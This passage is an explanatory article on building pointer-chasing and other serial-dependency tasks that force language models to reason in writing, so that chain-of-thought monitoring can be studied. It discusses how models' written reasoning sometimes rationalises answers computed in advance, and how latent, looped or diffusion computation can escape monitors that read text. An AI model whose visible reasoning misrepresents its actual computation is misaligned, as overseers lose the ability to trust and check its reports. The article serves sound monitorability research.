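# Designing tasks with serial dependencies that force language models to rely on written reasoning

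## What it means for a task to need written reasoning

A language model is a program that produces text one small piece at a time. It can answer a question immediately, which researchers call a direct answer, or it can first write out intermediate steps. The text between the question and the final answer is its written reasoning, or chain of thought. For many questions, writing out the steps makes little difference. A necessity-inducing task is one that the model solves reliably with written reasoning but answers no better than guessing without it. Researchers build such tasks to study written reasoning in cases where the model depends on it. They usually use a long series of small steps in which each step needs the result of the one before.

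### Tokens, layers and the forward pass

Models read and write tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Nearly all leading models are transformers, which send the input through a stack of layers. Each token enters the first layer as a list of numbers. Each layer revises that list, using the layer below's output for that token and the tokens before it. After the last layer, the model turns the last token's list into a probability for every possible next token and picks one. One run of the input through all the layers is called a forward pass, and it produces one token. The program running the model then adds that token to the input and starts the next pass.

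A model has a fixed number of layers, so a longer question gives each layer more to compute in parallel but adds no layers. As a result, information can travel at most as many steps in one pass as the model has layers (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026, *Ceiling of a Task*).

Suppose a model is given a row of numbered boxes, each holding the number of another box, and has to follow the trail. If it reaches box 17 at its top layer, it has no layers left to look up what that box contains. Another pass does not help by itself, because information moves only up the layers and forward along the text. Layer 20 of the new pass can read what layer 19 computed at earlier tokens, but layer 1 cannot read what the top layer computed. If the model writes "17", the number enters the next pass at the bottom, and all the layers are available for the next lookup. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni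 and colleagues (2025) conclude that any sufficiently long series of dependent steps must pass through the written reasoning at some point, and they describe that text as the model's working memory.

This argument depends on the architecture. A looped transformer runs the same layers several times before it produces a token, so by the measure in Redwood Research's *an operationalization of opaque serial depth*, its depth per token is the depth of one loop times the number of loops. Other experimental designs skip the written token and feed the internal lists of numbers back into the bottom layer. In September 2026, The Information reported that OpenAI had used looping in its Astra model. According to Hashim (2026), in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, did not deny this and said that the depth of Astra's computation was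 within a factor of two of GPT-4's. If so, Astra still has to write down long calculations, but it might be able to directly answer a task that was just too hard for an older model to answer that way.

### Serial and parallel work

One person adding the numbers 3, 1, 4, 1, 5, 9, 2 and 6 from left to right performs seven additions in a row. Four people can add them in pairs and get 4, 5, 14 and 8 in a single round. A second round gives 9 and 22, and a third gives 31. Adding in pairs still takes seven additions, but it finishes in three rounds. The number of rounds grows slowly as the list gets longer. Sixteen numbers take four rounds, and a hundred take seven.

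Following eight links through the same boxes from a starting box takes eight steps by the obvious method, because you have to open each box to learn which one comes next. Three extra helpers would not speed it up.

In *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis*, Liu, Preechakul and colleagues (2025) draw the same contrast with Sudoku. Many easy puzzles may take as much total computation as one hard puzzle, but extra processors speed up only the easy ones, where a solver can fill in many blanks independently. A forward pass can do a great deal of work in parallel but only a limited number of steps in sequence, so the number of dependent steps strains it much more than the total amount of work.

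The serial depth of a task is the smallest number of steps that must happen one after another, however many others can run in parallel. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) define this precisely for neural networks in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*. They break a computation into simple operations on at most two numbers and measure the longest path from input to output, using the arrangement of operations that makes this path shortest. They also limit the size of the arrangement, because a huge lookup table could otherwise replace any calculation. Finding the true minimum is hard, so in practice they compute an upper bound. A task designer likewise usually knows only the shallowest method found so far.

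The nominal steps of a task are the steps as its designer wrote them, and their number can far exceed the task's serial depth. The sum above has seven nominal steps and a depth of three. With enough helpers, a team could also follow eight links through the boxes in three rounds. They would first work out where two links lead from every box at once, then combine those results to find where four links lead, and then eight. A method like this, which gets the answer in far fewer dependent steps than the nominal count, is a parallel shortcut, even if it is sometimes wrong. Liu and colleagues caution that a problem can be serial in general while a parallel method handles most of the instances that occur in practice. This matters for task design because a model is only ever given particular instances.

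The guessing baseline is the highest accuracy a model can get by guessing, without following the steps. With four equally common answer options, it is 25%. If "yes" is correct for 70% of the items, it is 70%, because a model can score that by always answering "yes".

### Why researchers want such tasks

AI companies and safety researchers read written reasoning to learn how a model reached an answer, and especially to catch misbehaviour early. This works only if the text reflects the computation that produced the answer. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes two routes from the prompt to the answer, one through the written steps and one that bypasses them. In *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*, Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026) use a closely related distinction from Emmons and colleagues (2025). Written reasoning can be rationalisation, which justifies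 an answer the model has already computed, or it can be the computation itself.

Rationalisation is common on ordinary questions. The most direct evidence comes from *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026), which tried to identify the final answer from unfinished reasoning in two large models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. The researchers trained a probe, a small classifier that predicts the answer from the model's internal numbers. They also cut the reasoning short and forced the model to answer, and had another model read the text so far and report whether it had reached a conclusion. On MMLU-Redux, an exam that mostly tests recall, the probe and the forced answers were accurate from the start, well before the model reading the text could find a conclusion. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, all three methods began near chance and improved together.

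Boppana and colleagues also measured the difference between the probe's rate of improvement and the reader's. For DeepSeek-R1 the difference was 0.417 on the recall exam and 0.012 on the science questions. For GPT-OSS it was 0.435 on the recall exam and still 0.227 on the science questions, so picking a hard exam may not be enough to make written reasoning necessary.

Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, made models answer after every sentence of their reasoning. The small model Qwen3-4B changed its answer in only 32% of queries, and it wrote 760 more tokens on average after the last change. The 32% is an average over quite different tasks, including one about choosing a software tool, where the answer almost never changed. But even on multiple-choice questions, the answer stayed the same for about half the items. A model can also settle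 on a choice before it writes anything. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, could sometimes predict, before a model had written any reasoning, whether it would call a tool. When they pushed the model's internal activations in the opposite direction, they flipped the behaviour in 7 to 79% of examples, depending on the model and the test, and the model often justified the flipped choice in its written reasoning.

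How much an error in written reasoning affects the final answer can depend on the difficulty of the task. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, planted an error in one written step, deleted everything after it and let the model continue. With Gemma-2-9B, altered numbers led to a wrong final answer in 3.9% of cases on grade-school maths problems and in 64.5% on a harder set of multistep arithmetic. The low figure is weaker evidence than it seems that the written reasoning was unnecessary, because the model keeps writing after the planted error and can redo the step in text. The result shows that the model could do without that particular step, but not whether it could have done without writing.

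Detailed written steps also don't prove that a task needs written reasoning. Korbak and colleagues distinguish the necessity to think out loud from the propensity to do so, and the propensity is strong. Dhoot and colleagues planted encoded hints in exam questions and found that models usually worked through the code in writing even when they could have decoded it in a single pass.

A researcher who picks a transcript at random does not know whether the written reasoning produced the answer or rationalised one the model already had. Studies of whether written steps reflect a model's computation need at least some cases where the answer cannot have come first. A necessity-inducing task provides such cases by requiring more serial computation than the model can do in one forward pass. Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) rely on this reasoning in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even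 When CoT Is Necessary*: if a model practically never gives an answer directly, its written reasoning cannot be a rationalisation of an answer it already had, although some influences on the answer may still go unmentioned.

### The two-sided standard

A task passes if the same model, on the same items, reaches high accuracy with written reasoning and only the guessing baseline without it.

A task needs written reasoning if the model does poorly when it answers directly and well when it reasons in writing. The second condition helps rule out other causes of poor direct answers. The instructions may be ambiguous, the single steps may be beyond the model, or the scoring script may reject correct answers in an unexpected format. In each of these cases the model also fails with written reasoning, so the results can't be used to measure what writing contributes. If accuracy with written reasoning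 is high, the model understands the question and can carry out every step, so the lack of written steps is the likely reason for the poor direct answers.

A task needs written reasoning only if accuracy without it falls to the baseline. Suppose a model scores 95% with written reasoning and 60% without, on questions with a baseline of 25%. Writing clearly helps, but the model can answer a large share of the questions directly, so a single transcript can't show whether its reasoning was needed. Dhoot and colleagues measure necessity as accuracy with reasoning minus accuracy without, which would be 0.35 here. A model that scores 40% with reasoning and 5% without also gets 0.35, even though it fails most of the task. The difference is a useful summary, but a designer needs to see both scores.

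A task tests the need for written reasoning more clearly when the model is unlikely to guess the answer. Bürger et al. count written reasoning as necessary only where the model's probability of giving the target answer directly is below 0.01. Guessing among four options would give a probability of 0.25, so they chose problems with many possible answers. In a controlled experiment, He et al. trained small transformers to combine a long series of operations into one. With written steps, the models were right at every length tested, up to 128 operations. When the experimenters replaced the finished steps with text that did not depend on them, accuracy fell to chance.

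Whether a task needs written reasoning depends on the model as much as on the task. In the experiments of Dhoot and colleagues, most models needed written reasoning to multiply multi-digit numbers, but for Claude Opus 4.8 it added at most 0.12 to accuracy. gpt-oss-120b needed written steps for logic puzzles that most models solved directly. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that better base models and some architectural changes improve reasoning without a written chain, so tasks need to be retested on newer models.

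Passing the standard also leaves open which of the written steps matter. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) sorts pairs of models and tasks by two separate measurements, whether written reasoning raises accuracy and whether individual steps matter, and some pairs show a large gain in accuracy although single steps hardly matter. Building and checking a task accordingly takes four stages:

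1. Choose the depth, meaning the number of dependent steps that should exceed what the model can do in one forward pass.
2. Choose a task family and build the items. The main families are pointer chasing (following links, as with the boxes), state tracking (keeping up with something through a series of changes), long calculations, and multi-hop questions, in which the result of one lookup decides what to look up next.
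3. Test direct answers, and try hard to raise them above the guessing baseline.
4. Test the written steps by changing or removing them and observing what happens to the answer.

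## Decide how many dependent steps the task must have

A task forces a model to write out its reasoning only if it has more dependent steps than the model can do in one forward pass. Complexity theory, the study of how much time, memory and parallel hardware problems require, lets a designer discard tasks whose steps only look dependent, but it does not settle whether 20 steps are enough for a particular model or whether the task needs 200.

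### Four classes of problems

Theorists describe parallel work with circuits. A circuit is a network of simple gates, each of which takes in bits (zeros and ones), combines them and passes on the result. Its size is the number of gates, and its depth is the number of gates on the longest path a signal can take through it. Gates that don't depend on each other can work at the same time, so the depth is the number of rounds the circuit needs. Theorists ask how fast the depth has to grow with the length of the input if the size can grow no faster than a fixed power of that length.

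TC0 is the class of problems that circuits of constant depth can solve using gates that take any number of inputs. A circuit for a million bits has more gates than one for ten bits, but no more layers of gates. Some are majority gates, which output 1 when more than half of their inputs are 1. These gates let a circuit count, so TC0 includes parity, the question of whether a string contains an odd number of ones. The obvious method for parity reads the bits one by one and switches between "odd" and "even" at every 1, so 1,000 bits make 1,000 nominal steps. A circuit that counts all the ones together needs only a few layers.

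TC0 matters here because a TC0 circuit can reproduce one forward pass of a transformer. William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved this in 2023 for models with a fixed number of layers and internal numbers that gain a little precision as the input grows. If the precision instead stays the same at every input length, He et al. note, the forward pass falls into a smaller class without majority gates, and no circuit in that class does noticeably better than chance at computing the parity of long strings.

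NC1 allows the depth to grow with the logarithm of the input length, using gates with two inputs. Its standard example uses the group A5, which consists of the 60 rearrangements of five objects, out of 120, that amount to an even number of swaps. The task is to take a list of these rearrangements and find the single one that has the same effect as applying the whole list in order. Counting does not help, because the order matters. But any two neighbours on the list combine into one rearrangement, so a circuit can merge the list in pairs and keep merging the results until one remains, which takes a logarithmic number of rounds.

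L, for logarithmic space, limits memory instead of depth. A program within this limit can remember a few positions in the input but has no room to copy it. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (Kurtulush, 2026) places pointer chasing in L. Someone following the trail of boxes only has to remember the current box and how many links are left. Pointer chasing also takes a logarithmic number of rounds with the doubling method from the boxes example.

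P, for polynomial time, is the class of problems that an ordinary step-by-step program can solve in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input length. One such problem is circuit evaluation, which means working out a circuit's output from its input bits. Nobody knows how to do this for every circuit in far fewer rounds than the circuit has levels. A general method would be a major discovery because it would speed up every problem in P, since programmers can translate any of them into a circuit to evaluate.

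Each class contains the ones above it in this table.

| Class | Limit | Example | Rounds for 1,024 nominal steps, by the shallowest known method |
|---|---|---|---|
| TC0 | Constant depth, gates that can count | Parity | A few, at any length |
| NC1 | Logarithmic depth, gates with two inputs | Products in A5 | About 10 |
| L | Logarithmic memory | Pointer chasing | About 10 |
| P | Polynomial time | Circuit evaluation | Up to about 1,000 |

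Liu and colleagues suspect that many useful problems are inherently serial, like circuit evaluation. Their serial scaling hypothesis is that progress in reasoning, decision-making and modelling dynamic systems requires more sequential computation, not just more parallel computation. One of their examples, Rule 110, is simple enough to use as a task. It is a row of cells, each on or off, with eight fixed rules that set a cell's next state from its current state and those of its two neighbours. Predicting a cell's state many steps later is, in the general case, as hard as any problem in P, but carelessly chosen starting rows may produce repeating patterns that are easy to predict.

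### The ceiling of a task

He and colleagues turned the comparison with circuits into a number. The ceiling of a task is the best accuracy that a constant-depth circuit can reach on it. For inputs of length n, a depth d and a size exponent s, they define

ceiling(n, d, s) = the highest Pr[C(x) = correct answer] over all circuits C with depth at most d and size at most n^s,

where x is an input drawn at random from the task. They fix the depth and size beforehand, because otherwise a lookup table would bring every ceiling to 100%.

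They then distinguish three degrees of seriality:

- A task is inherently serial if no family of constant-depth circuits gets every input right.
- It is average-case serial if its ceiling stays below 100% by some fixed margin once the inputs are long enough.
- It is maximally serial if its ceiling comes down to the guessing baseline.

Liu and colleagues also use the term "inherently serial", but they define it much more strictly. They count a problem as parallel if its depth grows no faster than a power of the logarithm of the input size, so A5 products and pointer chasing are parallel by their definition.

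A necessity-inducing task needs the maximal degree of serial dependence. An inherently serial task can still be easy on almost every input a model sees. He and colleagues give the example of A5 lists in which all but three rearrangements leave the objects in place. A shallow circuit can pick out those three and combine them, so it answers nearly every item correctly, even though A5 products are hard in general. Adding steps that change nothing does not increase a task's serial depth.

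In an average-case serial task, a shallow circuit can still learn part of the answer. For example, the list might draw from all 120 rearrangements of five items, which form the group S5. Each rearrangement is even or odd, depending on how many swaps it takes. By counting the odd ones, the circuit can learn whether the overall result is even or odd, which rules out half of the answers and raises its chance of guessing right from 1 in 120 to 1 in 60. In general, a shallow method that narrows the answer down to m candidates can reach an accuracy of at least 1/m. The gain is small in S5, but if the question asked only whether the final arrangement was even or odd, the same count would give the whole answer.

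Random A5 lists give away no information of this kind, so a shallow circuit can do no better on them than guessing, which is right 1 time in 60. He and colleagues prove this by showing that random lists are as hard as the worst ones. They start with any list, however difficult. Between each pair of neighbours, they insert a random rearrangement followed by its reverse, and they merge the inserted pieces into the items beside them. They also add one random piece at each end. Every item now looks random, but the insertions in the middle cancel out, so anyone who knows the two end pieces can recover the original answer from the new one. If a shallow circuit did even slightly better than guessing on random lists, another could therefore disguise a difficult list in many different ways, run all the copies in parallel and work out the correct answer from the pattern of results. This means the designer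 can draw A5 items at random instead of searching for hard ones.

By the necessity theorem, if an experimenter replaces a model's finished reasoning with text that does not depend on it (a restatement of the question, for example) and then asks for the answer, the model's accuracy is at most the task's ceiling. This is true of every transformer, whatever its training, and on a maximally serial task it means the model can only guess.

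The proof relies on the fact that once the experimenter replaces the model's reasoning, the answer depends only on the question and the replacement text, so the passes the model spent writing no longer matter. Its accuracy is therefore the same as that of a procedure that produces the replacement text directly and then runs the model once. A constant-depth circuit can do each of these two stages. A circuit that does one after the other is deeper but still has constant depth, and no circuit of that depth and size can exceed the ceiling.

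The theorem applies only if a shallow circuit can produce the replacement text. If the experimenter pastes in reasoning that a second model wrote about the same question, the theorem does not apply, because that text contains the results of the second model's serial computation.

### Whether TC0 and NC1 really differ

The necessity theorem needs no unproved assumption, but the 1-in-60 ceiling for A5 assumes that TC0 and NC1 are different classes, which has not been proved. If they were the same, constant-depth circuits could compute A5 products exactly and the ceiling would be 100%.

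This still appears to be unproved in early December 2026. He and colleagues listed it as open in September, and the major results that AI systems have produced since then concern other questions. Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026), a blog post by the theorist Lance Fortnow, covers OpenAI's October release of solutions to 372 open problems. One solution proves that random choices give no extra power to programs with logarithmic memory, which does not settle the relation between TC0 and NC1. Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), also by Fortnow, explains a November proof that separates two classes of algebraic circuits. These circuits add and multiply numbers, and results about them do not carry over directly to circuits that work on bits.

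Most theorists expect TC0 and NC1 to differ, but that expectation deserves slightly less trust than it did a year ago. Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) mentions in passing that an algorithm refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a similarly trusted conjecture that certain logic problems take exponential time. The risk for someone building a task is small, because even if TC0 and NC1 are equal, the shallow circuits might be enormous, and a model would still have to learn one.

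### Why no theorem certifies a length

The ceiling on A5 products applies only to sufficiently long lists, and the required length depends on the circuit's depth and size. A model with more layers may need longer lists before the ceiling applies, and nobody has worked out how much longer. The theorem does not rule out a model that answers directly at 50 steps, or at 500.

Lijie Chen, Binghui Peng and Hongxun Wu proved a bound in 2024 that does name a length, and it needs no unproved assumption. It concerns function composition, which is like following a trail through several rows of boxes, with a new row for every step. A transformer with L layers cannot compose L functions if

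H × d × p ≤ n^(2^(−4L)).

Here n is the prompt length in tokens, H is the number of attention heads (the parts of a layer that fetch information from other tokens), d is how many numbers each head handles, and p is the number of bits per number.

Kurtulush calculated how large n must be before this applies. Qwen-2.5-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, has 28 layers and 28 heads per layer. Each head handles 128 numbers of 16 bits, so the left side is 28 × 128 × 16 = 57,344. Solving for n means raising 57,344 to the power 2^112, which gives about 10^(10^34.4) tokens. For the 32-billion-parameter version, which has 64 layers, the figure is about 10^(10^77.8). The prompts in Kurtulush's experiments had between a hundred and a few thousand tokens.

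A large step count also may not force a model to write out its reasoning if neighbouring steps can be combined in pairs. Each round of combining halves the number of steps, so 64 steps take six rounds and 1,024 take ten. The models that Kurtulush tested have 28 to 64 layers. If one layer could do one round, the shallowest model could combine 1,024 steps in ten layers and more than 268 million in all 28.

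A real model is unlikely to get that far, because it would have to learn the method in training and carry out every round without error. Without writing, the small transformers that He and colleagues trained, which had two to eight layers, kept track of only about 8 to 110 A5 products. They also failed at a group called A4 × Z5, even though an exact shallow method exists for it. Their accuracy without written steps was 1 in 4 on lists of 128, because training had found only part of the method. So a low ceiling guarantees that a model will fail on long enough inputs, but a model with a high ceiling may fail too.

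### How deep current models are

Layers are an awkward unit for measuring a model's serial budget because it is not obvious what counts as a layer. Brown-Cohen and colleagues instead apply their measure of serial depth to the computation between two points where a person can read what the model has produced, and call this opaque serial depth. In an ordinary transformer, the readable points are the tokens, so the measure covers one forward pass.

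For the Gemma 3 family, the upper bounds range from 4,490 operations for the 1-billion-parameter model to 11,662 for the 27-billion-parameter model, each at its maximum context length. The bound for the smallest model is 4,370 + 8 × log2(T), where T is the number of tokens. Doubling the text adds only 8 operations because each sum is counted as rounds of pairwise addition.

It would be a mistake to read these figures as the number of task steps a model can manage. Redwood Research give an approximate formula for their own version of the measure, NLS depth, which makes the exchange rate clearer:

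NLS depth ≈ L × (4 × log2(d) + log2(S) + 17),

with L layers, lists of d numbers for each token and a text of S tokens, and with both logarithms rounded up. Take a model with 60 layers, lists of 4,096 numbers and a text of 131,072 tokens. Each layer contributes 48 + 17 + 17 = 82 operations, and the whole pass has a depth of 4,920. But information still moves between tokens only once per layer. Those 4,920 operations therefore pay for at most 60 dependent lookups in the text.

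NLS depth, or depth separated by "natural-language-rooted" nodes, differs from the original measure mainly in what it counts as readable. A node (a point in the computation) qualifies if pre-training taught the model to produce human-understandable output there, later changes have not added new kinds of output, and nobody has altered the model to treat that output as a different kind of data. Ordinary fine-tuning and reinforcement learning don't change NLS depth, even if they make the written reasoning hard to follow, so developers can work it out before training the model.

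Redwood Research found no openly available model with ordinary written reasoning that had a depth above 17,000. They recommend giving a secret model's depth as a multiple of a known model's, and task designers can use the same comparison. If a new model is twice as deep as the one a task was built for, the task's old test results are no longer a safe guide.

Doubling the depth allows about twice as many steps on a task with no shortcut, but it can square the number on a task where each round halves the steps that remain. For example, 6 rounds of halving cover 64 steps, and 12 rounds cover 4,096.

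### Architectures that change the budget

If Astra's depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's, the looping that OpenAI reportedly uses in Astra can have added only a limited amount of depth. But Redwood Research think that OpenAI's other recent models may have been shallower than GPT-4, in which case Astra could be two or three times as deep as those models.

Recurrence can add far more, because a recurrent network passes a hidden state from each token to the next. The longest unreadable path then grows with the length of the text as well as the number of layers. Some designs, such as Mamba, also carry a hidden state along the text, but a parallel calculation gives the same result, and Redwood Research counts Mamba as only moderately deeper than a comparable transformer.

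In latent reasoning, the model feeds its internal numbers back instead of writing tokens, so a thousand steps make the computation a thousand times as deep as a single pass. If the model can also store those numbers and read them in later sessions, Brown-Cohen and colleagues can give no bound on depth in terms of its layers and tokens. The necessity theorem extends to latent reasoning, but the experimenter then has to replace the latent steps as well as the visible text, because replacing only the text would leave most of the calculation in place.

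Diffusion models are harder to classify. They start from a block of random tokens and revise the whole block repeatedly. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) calculates a bound on the depth of a Google model that passes two things from one revision to the next: the current tokens and a list of numbers for each position. If those intermediate states count as unreadable, the bound is 608,016, which is 28.6 times that of the corresponding Gemma 4 model. If they count as readable, it is 23,571, or 1.1 times. The larger figure assumes the maximum of 48 revisions, but the model usually stops after 12 to 16, which would make the depth about a third as large.

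Engels and colleagues argue for the lower figure. When they cut the information in the lists down to the eight most likely tokens at each position, the model did as well on their benchmarks as before. Redwood Research counts DiffusionGemma as deep because its training did not tie the lists of numbers to human-understandable text. This disagreement matters for monitoring, but for task design the higher figure is safer whenever the experimenter sees and edits only the finished text, because the model can do a dozen or more revisions before that text exists. Those revisions are serial computation whether or not someone could decode them.

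The theoretical benefit of diffusion is less clear. Liu and colleagues prove that a diffusion model built on a constant-depth network stays within TC0 even with infinitely many steps. He and colleagues argue that the revisions can serve the same purpose as written reasoning if their number grows with the input. The two papers agree that models stay within TC0 when the number of revisions is fixed in advance, as it normally is. This limits them on long enough inputs, but a fixed number of revisions may be plenty for a task with 30 steps.

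### Choosing the family and the length

In practice, designers choose the task family from theory and the number of steps by measurement. Kurtulush's experiments show why layer counts and class labels cannot replace that measurement. GSM8K's grade-school word problems take two to eight steps each, so Qwen-2.5-7B, with 28 layers, has several layers for every step. Yet it got only 23.1% of them right when answering directly, against 91.1% with written reasoning. The 64-layer model got 39.9% right directly and 93.8% with written reasoning. Across the experiments, direct accuracy fell as problems needed more steps, while accuracy with written reasoning stayed roughly level.

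A few dependent steps therefore lowered accuracy substantially but did not make writing necessary. Random guessing would almost never produce the right number on GSM8K, so 23.1% is far above chance. Kurtulush labels the problems P-complete, meaning that they are among the hardest in P, but complexity classes describe families of problems that can grow without limit, and these stop at eight steps. Ordinary benchmarks are also hard to label. When Kurtulush had another model sort 964 items by the kind of computation they involve, its agreement with his own labels was 0.293, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

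A designer is better off with a synthetic family of tasks whose length is adjustable. The designer can use theory to rule out families in which counting gives the answer or narrows it down, and to identify those, such as Rule 110, for which nobody knows a general shortcut. The next step is to generate items at 4, 8, 16, 32 steps and so on, and measure the accuracy of direct answers at each length. Doubling is sensible because a model that combines steps in pairs needs just one more round each time, so adding only a few steps may not affect it at all. The designer should use a length at which direct-answer accuracy has fallen to the guessing baseline and stays there at the next doubling. Much longer tasks only give the model more chances to make mistakes in its written work.

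## Build a pointer-chasing task

Pointer chasing is the easiest of the four families to build, because every step is the same simple lookup. The prompt contains a table that links each name to another name. The question gives a starting name and asks where someone lands after k hops. In this tiny example the answer is "glove":

```
lamp -> river
stone -> lamp
river -> glove
horse -> stone
glove -> horse

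Start at "stone" and follow 3 links. Reply with one word.
```

A usable item has a hundred rows or more. This recipe produces one:

1. Choose n common words that are single tokens for the model.
2. Put the words in a random order, link each one to the next and link the last to the first, so that the links form one closed loop.
3. Print the links in a new random order.
4. Pick a starting word at random and ask for the word k hops further on, with k no larger than n/2.
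5. Make a new table for every item. If solved examples in the prompt share a table with the question, they give away some of its k-hop answers.

The program that generates the item can also record every word along the trail, so the designer can check the written steps as well as the answer.

### Choose the words, the table size and the question

Single-token words keep a direct answer within one forward pass. If the answer takes three tokens, the model gets three passes, and names that begin alike (Marion, Marcus) make the first token easier to guess. Many models use different tokens for a word at the start of a line and the same word after a space, so the designer should check both. *Do Transformers Use Their Depth Adaptively?* (Curth, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026) uses a task about chains of 2 to 10 family relations, and leaves out in-law relations because most models split those words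 into several tokens.

Curth and colleagues' results also show why the prompt should state the form of the answer. In Phi-4-Reasoning, the correct relation was the top candidate at some middle layers for up to half of the ten-hop stories. At the last layer this fell to 10%, and the top candidate was often an underscore. They suspect this was partly because the prompt format differed from the one the model had learned in training. A designer who looked only at the output would have underestimated what the model could work out in a single pass.

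For a table of n words that forms a single loop, a random guess is right about 1/n of the time. That is 1% for 100 words, so getting below the 0.01 limit that Bürger and colleagues used requires a somewhat larger table, such as 200 words. The size alone should not cause trouble for a current model. Dai and Fan (2026), in *A Minimal Probe of Task Modeling in Language Models*, found that three recent models could look up a single entry without error in tables of up to 1,000 rows.

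The question can come before or after the table. If it comes first, the model can pick out the first link of the trail as it reads. If it comes last, the model reads every row before it sees the starting word, so any work it does while reading has to be useful for every possible start. Putting the question last is therefore stricter, but the designer should also test direct answers with the question first.

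### Remove the shortcuts in the layout

If the rows follow the order of the trail, the model can count lines instead of following links. For example, if the starting word is on the left of row 12 and the question asks for 8 hops, the answer is on the right of row 19, which the model can find with one addition. Shuffling the rows removes this shortcut.

Dai and Fan shuffled the links in their pointer-chasing task, in which a model must find the number attached to the last word of a chain. They also made sure that this number never equalled the number of links, so that a model couldn't find it by counting lines. But if each prompt contains just one chain, as their description suggests, the last word is the only one with no link leading out of it. A model could still search for that word directly and ignore the rest of the chain.

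Adding decoy chains only partly prevents a model from finding the end point without following the chain. Suppose the table holds eight separate chains, and the question asks where one of them ends. Eight words appear on the right of a row but never on the left, and a model can check all the words for this in parallel. Picking one of the eight at random is right 12.5% of the time, however many rows the table has. A closed loop has no end points because every word appears once on each side, and the links outside the path being traced serve as distractors.

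A loop has two drawbacks. First, it has no natural stopping point, so the model has to count its hops as it writes. For long trails, the prompt should ask the model to number the hops, because a counting error otherwise looks like a failed lookup. Second, a model can follow the loop backwards. In the example above, three hops forward from "stone" lead to the same word as two hops back. In a loop of 100 words, three backward lookups would answer a question about 97 hops, so the recipe limits k to half the table size.

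Yes-or-no questions are riskier than questions that ask for a name. In *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer*, Chen (2026) trained small looped transformers to decide whether a path leads from one point in a network to another. Chen restricted attention so that information could cross only one link per step. After one step, information from the start of a 12-link path could not have reached its end, so accuracy should have been about 50%. But models trained to answer after every step scored 65 to 69%. Chen thinks they probably relied on clues such as how many links left the starting point. In a single loop, every word has exactly one link in and one link out, so these clues carry no information.

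A task with more meaningful links can need several rounds of changes to remove shortcuts. Chen also built one from sentences about parents and children, in which the model judges whether a stated relation between two people is correct. Shuffling the sentences and adding irrelevant ones prevented the model from using their position or number. But in a chain made up only of parents, counting the word "parent" gives the answer, so Chen made each chain go up through parents and then down through children. The length of the chain still gave a clue, because an odd number of links always puts the two people an odd number of generations apart. Chen therefore made the generation gap in each wrong answer odd or even to match the correct one.

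Even then, the model judged 69.8% of five-link chains correctly after one step, compared with 81.7% after twelve. These were yes-or-no questions, so a shallow method still accounted for much of the model's accuracy above chance. Arbitrary links between words are safer because a model can't add them up to get the answer.

### Why a random table loses answers

A simpler way to fill the table is to draw a random word for the right-hand side of each row. Two rows can then lead to the same word, and trails that merge never separate, so the number of possible answers shrinks with every hop.

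Let x_k be the share of the n words on which a trail of k hops can end, so x_0 = 1. A word can be the end of a trail of k + 1 hops only if at least one possible end of a k-hop trail links to it. There are about n × x_k of those, and each has a 1 − 1/n chance of linking somewhere else. This gives the recurrence

x_(k+1) = 1 − (1 − 1/n)^(n × x_k) ≈ 1 − e^(−x_k).

The first eight values are 0.632, 0.469, 0.374, 0.312, 0.268, 0.235, 0.210 and 0.189. Of 100 words, about 19 can therefore still be the answer after eight hops. (The recurrence is an approximation for large tables, and the exact average for 100 words is closer to 20.)

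A model can benefit from this without working out which 19 words are left. If it always names the word that appears most often on the right, it is correct about 4% of the time, four times the intended baseline. Many trails also run into a short loop. In a random table of 100 words, 31% of eight-hop trails and 76% of sixteen-hop trails repeat a word, so these trails need fewer different lookups than their hop count suggests.

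If each word appears exactly once on the right, all 100 words remain possible answers after any number of hops. Short loops can still occur, and the starting word has an 8% chance of being in a loop of eight words or fewer. Linking all the words into one loop, as in the recipe, also prevents short loops.

### Pointer doubling

No layout of the table removes the main parallel shortcut, pointer doubling, which is how the team of helpers followed eight links through the boxes in three rounds. Take a loop of 20 words called A to T, and suppose the question asks for eight hops from A. The three rounds are:

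1. Every row looks up the word it links to and copies that word's link. A links to B and B links to C, so A's two-hop entry is C. The other rows do the same at the same time.
2. Every row looks up its two-hop word and copies that word's two-hop entry. For A this is C's entry, E, which is four hops from A.
3. Every row looks up its four-hop word and copies that word's four-hop entry. For A this is E's entry, I, which is eight hops from A.

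| Row | 1 hop | 2 hops | 4 hops | 8 hops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | C | E | I |
| C | D | E | G | K |
| E | F | G | I | M |

Other distances are combinations of these jumps. Thirteen hops, for instance, are a jump of eight, one of four and one of one. This method requires extra parallel work. In a table of 100 words, the three rounds needed to build the eight-hop jumps take 300 lookups, while following the trail for eight hops takes eight.

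Shuffling the table makes this harder for a language model, because tokens can draw only on earlier text and half of the links lead to a row further down. After one reading, this method can fill in the two-hop entry for only half of the rows, the four-hop entry for one in eight, and the eight-hop entry for one in 128. Repeating the table makes this easier, because rows in a later copy can use everything in the earlier ones.

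*Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* (Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky, 2024) studies a version of pointer chasing that avoids this obstacle because every hop leads backwards. The input is a string of letters. Each hop goes to the previous occurrence of the current letter, then moves to the letter right after it. In the string "baebcabebdea", the last letter is "a". The previous "a" is followed by "b", so one hop leads to that "b". The previous "b" is followed by "c", so two hops lead to "c".

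They proved that a transformer can do k hops at every position in the string with

layers = ⌊log2(k)⌋ + 2,

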